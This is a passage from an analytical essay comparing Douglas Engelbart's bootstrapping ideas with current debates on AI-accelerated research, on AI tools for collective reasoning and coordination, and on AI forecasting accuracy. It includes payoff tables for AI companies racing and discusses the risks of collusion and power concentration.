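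The other objection is that Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may come from the same advance that OpenAI made earlier with reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes, in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced these models. Nobody credited AI assistants then, because they weren't good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the general point, finding that three of its four measures of capability accelerated and that reasoning models drove the change.

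OpenAI has a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

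A change that sudden looks like gains compounding, but it could also be a company catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Pachocki himself thinks AI could bring an avalanche in pretraining as soon as 2027.

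Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of the difference came from later training. Even so, the companies take the possibility of a loop seriously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

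### Whether the new loop is strong enough

In this debate, Davidson (2026) comes closest to estimating k, in *Updates from METR report*. He asks whether AI's improvement of AI would keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed, and divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After METR's report, he judged the first stage much stronger than he had before, and the second and third slightly stronger. The second worries him most, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. He concludes that it "could still go either way."

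A doubling of pace doesn't show whether the gains compound, since a k of 0.9 and a k of 1.1 both produce large gains in the early rounds. It would help to see whether the pace keeps rising when computing power doesn't grow any faster.

None of this shows that Engelbart's own loop could have compounded. His tools moved text around while people did the thinking, and Yudkowsky gave that as the reason the gains would run out. Today's models write code and suggest ideas, so they do some of the work that Yudkowsky said a text editor couldn't help with. That partly answers Hanson's question about why AI should be different.

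Hanson's doubt that a small group could leave everyone else behind has held up better so far. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up first and led the field for a while, then Anthropic sped up and caught up with it. If OpenAI's lead had been compounding strongly since 2024, catching up should have been much harder.

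## The same reasoning in the debate about AI risk

Hanson and Yudkowsky used Engelbart's laboratory to argue about how fast an AI might improve itself. Engelbart's 1951 reasoning is closer to a different argument, about the people who build and govern AI. According to this argument, whether AI leads to catastrophe depends largely on civilizational competence, meaning how well a society notices dangers, understands them, coordinates and acts in time. On this view, anyone who raises that competence reduces the risk, even without knowing how to make an AI safe.

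### The argument from competence

Raymond Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, gives a short version:

1. Almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, it will be because they reasoned badly, failed to act together or couldn't steer their institutions.
2. Above some level of competence, possibly a high one, a society could remove most of the extinction risk that it creates for itself.
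3. As AI becomes more dangerous, it will also make possible huge improvements in how people reason and coordinate.

He concludes that improving collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy for preventing extinction, perhaps ahead of technical alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. A society that could reliably decide not to build a dangerous AI could take as long as it needed to solve alignment.

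The first premise is weakest where a few people could do the damage. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. If one person in ten million wanted the same thing, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen expects advanced AI to help people find one sooner. Raymond Douglas accepts that governments might need to become much stronger to prevent this kind of misuse, and that democratic oversight would have to grow with them to avoid a stable dictatorship.

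A commenter questioned the second premise, arguing that nobody ever finishes improving a society's judgment. Raymond Douglas agreed and settled for the goal of reaching a tipping point, after which people can keep solving new problems as they come up. This goal is more modest and closer to Engelbart's, since he never suggested that humanity would run out of problems.

### Why institutions fail

Yudkowsky had already written a pessimistic diagnosis of institutions in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. MIRI (2017), the AI research institute he co-founded, announced it as a work on "civilizational dysfunction". The book's main question is when a person should expect to do something unusually well. Engelbart asked much the same question when he ruled out a career in economics.

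Yudkowsky sorts the causes of civilizational failure into three groups:

- The people who make a decision aren't the ones who benefit from getting it right.
- Some people know things that others can't easily check, so good information goes unused.
- Everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody gains by leaving alone, although a better one would be just as stable.

He considers the third the most important. Made-up payoffs for two AI companies show how it works:

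| One company's payoff | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If both companies race, each gets a payoff of 1. A company that slowed down alone would get 0, so neither slows down. If both slowed down, each would get 3, and neither would gain by going back to racing. Each only needs to be confident that the other will slow down too, and better communication might be enough for that.

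If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and both will race even if they understand the situation perfectly. They need an agreement with a penalty and a way to detect cheating. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other company slows down reduces the 4 to 2 and restores the first game.

Tools for reasoning and communication could therefore help a lot in the first game but little in the second. They may help even less when decision-makers don't benefit, because a well-informed official can still have no reason to act.

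In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy thinker will conclude that institutions everywhere are failing, whether or not they are. He thinks the US health care system really is broken, and that people can learn this from economists who describe the details. The warning also applies to Engelbart, who believed people were falling behind but had no measurements to show it.

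### What the three proposals would build

Raymond Douglas names few specific tools. He wants AI that helps people reason and coordinate, along with some automated research in fields such as game theory and political science. He would also put serious effort into working out what a sufficiently competent society would look like, and whether one is feasible.

In *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists*, Oliver Sourbut, a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, describes people as "distressingly underequipped" for the challenges they face. He prefers building software now to teaching people better habits of thought, a few at a time, or changing their brains with genetic engineering or implants, which he expects to arrive too late. To find tools worth building, he suggests that a designer choose an important kind of decision and look at what people observe, how they interpret it, how they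 decide and what they can do about it. The designer would then ask what software might help wherever people do badly. A negotiation, for example, can fail because the parties never find each other, because they fall out while bargaining, or because neither can check that the other is keeping its word, and each failure calls for a different tool.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues at a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the most concrete of the three. It describes 19 tools in five groups:

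- **Collective epistemics** covers tools for judging claims. They would add context to misleading posts, show how reliable a speaker has been in the past, and trace a figure back to its origin.
- **Angels-on-the-shoulder** are personal helpers that prepare briefings before a decision or warn people who are about to do something they may regret.
- **Strategic awareness** includes forecasts on demand, scenario planning and automated analysis of public information.
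- **Coordination** tools would help large groups find where they agree, and negotiate complicated bargains on each party's behalf.
- **Assurance and privacy** tools would settle disputes cheaply and check that people are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets.

The last group matters most in the second game because the companies can't punish cheating they can't detect, though someone would still have to impose the penalty after cheating was detected.

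These proposals come from one small circle. Sourbut wrote several of the more detailed Forethought sketches with Cotton-Barratt, and the overview thanks Raymond Douglas for his input. The agreement between the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### How close this is to Engelbart

| | Engelbart | The AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | Complexity and urgency grow faster than people's ability to cope | AI raises the stakes and the pace faster than institutions adapt |
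| What to improve first | The people who solve problems | The same |
| Means | Computers, together with new language, methods and training | Mostly software, much of it using AI |
| How gains build on themselves | A team uses its tools to build better tools | Better judgment and coordination help people develop more such tools |
| Source of danger | Many problems at once | Mainly one technology |
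| Source of the remedy | A new technology that he didn't blame for the problems | The same technology that creates the danger |

The last two rows of the table make the modern argument more urgent. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, considers the possibility that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade. If people then had a tenth of the time for each decision, urgency would rise tenfold, and by Engelbart's formula so would difficulty, even if no problem became more complex. Capability would have to grow tenfold just to keep the gap from widening.

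Tainter's worry that solutions add their own complexity applies more directly to the AI proposals than to Engelbart's plan. Engelbart could hope that computers would mostly help, whereas the people proposing to use AI know that they would be relying on the technology they fear.

The feedback also differs. Bootstrapping happened inside one laboratory, while Raymond Douglas hopes that a society with better judgment will see the value of improving it further and spend more on doing so. That loop could draw on a whole society's resources, but each cycle requires far more people to change their behavior. Nobody seems to have estimated how strong this feedback would be.

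Engelbart focused more on changing the users than the AI proposals do, although Qureshi recommends teaching institutions to use the tools and fitting the tools into existing procedures. Changing the users proved hard even with Engelbart's own staff.

### Anticipation, not influence

None of the three proposals cites Engelbart, and neither does Qureshi's article, which makes the general case for them. Engelbart reached much of the argument first, but there is no evidence that these authors got it from him. They may have picked up some of it indirectly, since Yudkowsky discussed Engelbart with a related group of readers in 2008. But the core idea is simple enough for people to find on their own. Anyone who thinks that problems are growing faster than people's ability to solve them is likely to consider improving that ability.

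Engelbart also doesn't appear to have especially feared AI. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Bardini's *Bootstrapping*, concludes from the book that Engelbart wasn't alarmed by a technological singularity, a point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. According to Bernstein, Engelbart even welcomed the prospect and thought people might as well face it with better intellectual tools.

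This is one man's short summary of another's interpretation, and Bernstein adds that Engelbart couldn't make the point clear when the two talked. "Welcomed" may be too strong, but the general picture fits the 1994 interview, where Engelbart warned of global disaster without blaming any particular technology. He told Eklund that the biggest obstacle to harnessing technology was how people perceived the future and its potential. He feared that people would do too little with computers. Today's authors would agree with him about facing a singularity with better tools, but they worry much more about reaching one.

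### Who would gain from greater competence

Engelbart's argument assumed that people would mostly use extra capability well, and the same assumption is a serious weakness in the AI version. Sourbut points out that coordination can also take the form of collusion, as in cartels and oligarchies. A group with better forecasts could also use them to gain money or influence, use those to get still better forecasts, and keep increasing its advantage over everyone else.

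*Epistemics and coordination* (2026), a critique by a supporter of these tools, makes this objection more specific. AI may eventually help everybody coordinate, but small groups will probably learn to collude first, so someone worried about a coup should not automatically welcome better coordination. And if a tool turns computing power into good decisions, the people with the most computing power will benefit most.

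The usual reply is to choose tools that help good uses more than bad ones. Qureshi thinks AI fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion. She also thinks that malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from failing to find a better deal. That is reasonable but incomplete, because the members of a cartel needn't be malicious to do harm if they care more about their own profits than about their customers.

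Some conflicts would also remain even if everyone had perfect information. *Epistemics and coordination* gives the example of people who would accept a risk to everyone for a better chance that AI saves their own lives or their parents'. Others would rather see the world destroyed than let an enemy country win. Negotiation tools may find compromises with some of these people, but the design of the negotiation will favor one side or another. Such conflicts limit what competence can achieve. Their existence is common ground, since Raymond Douglas lists irreconcilable values among the difficulties of his own plan.

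The internet is an uncomfortable precedent. One commenter told Raymond Douglas that in 1980 he would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions than a 2025 language model. It made things both better and worse. Another commenter blamed companies' shift to measuring and maximizing engagement. In this account, the early network was fairly cooperative, and then Facebook found that anger kept people on the site. If that is right, good tools can become harmful when their owners have other goals, and AI companies face commercial pressure too.

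Raymond Douglas agreed that current AI would by default have mixed effects, but he saw reasons to hope for better this time. The heads of AI companies are somewhat worried about causing extinction, whereas a social media executive may be content with a product that is bad for the world. Only a few people control AI, so they may be easier to influence. Much of the benefit could come from informing a small number of powerful decision-makers.

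Qureshi's answer to the danger of a power grab is to give the tools to many people, because otherwise the most powerful people will have the best ones. A project that starts with heads of government and AI companies may work faster, but it increases the advantage of the people she wants to counterbalance. Tools for checking agreements avoid some of this problem, because when powerful people adopt them, others can more easily hold those people to their promises.

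### Whether people would use the tools in time

Engelbart had seen how slowly people adopt a tool that already works. He expected his 1968 demonstration to attract a lot of interest over the following year. Instead, he told Eklund, visitors would say "Wow" and see no connection with their own future, as if they had watched people levitate in a laboratory and then gone home.

Government institutions may be even harder to persuade. According to *Epistemics and coordination*, the institutions for democratic oversight and international coordination matter most, but their procedures are designed to resist technological fads. Trust is another obstacle. In a discussion under Forethought's newsletter, a team member agreed that trust in the models is important and that some tools may have to wait for it. The team member suggested that tests for bias and manipulation would help. A reader replied that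 even if the tools were perfectly fair, half the public might think them biased to the left and the other half to the right. The reader proposed a separate model with fully public training data.

Time is also short. Qureshi notes that researchers had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. If dangerous AI were a few years away, tools that took that long would arrive too late to help. She argues that even a few months could matter, for instance if tools for checking compliance arrived early enough to secure a safety agreement. Companies will build some of the tools anyway, such as forecasting tools for financial traders, so she recommends working on those with little commercial value.

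Raymond Douglas has a good answer to part of the speed objection. He thought in 2025 that people were getting far less out of existing models than they could, and that a model like Claude 4 might be enough for anything that everyone needs to use. International coordination and oversight of AI laboratories may need stronger models, but far fewer people would have to adopt those. He concedes that the plan fails if AI advances very fast. AI progress has accelerated since then, which improves the tools but shortens the time for using them, so it doesn't clearly help his case.

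### Forecasting

Researchers have measured one component of these plans, AI forecasting, fairly well. Forethought wants anyone to be able to type in a question about the future and get a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

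The bots had trailed the professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, so only the best bots nearly tied with the professionals. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events exceptionally well.

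Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much such results prove. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it makes a fair point that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. According to Metaculus, the questions in the spring contest resolved between January and May 2026. Governments deciding how to handle AI often need to look years ahead, and a good record over a few months is weaker evidence of accuracy over that span.

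Institutions also may not use better forecasts. Qureshi's own examples of bad decisions include governments ignoring climate scientists' forecasts for decades and reacting poorly to early warnings about COVID-19.
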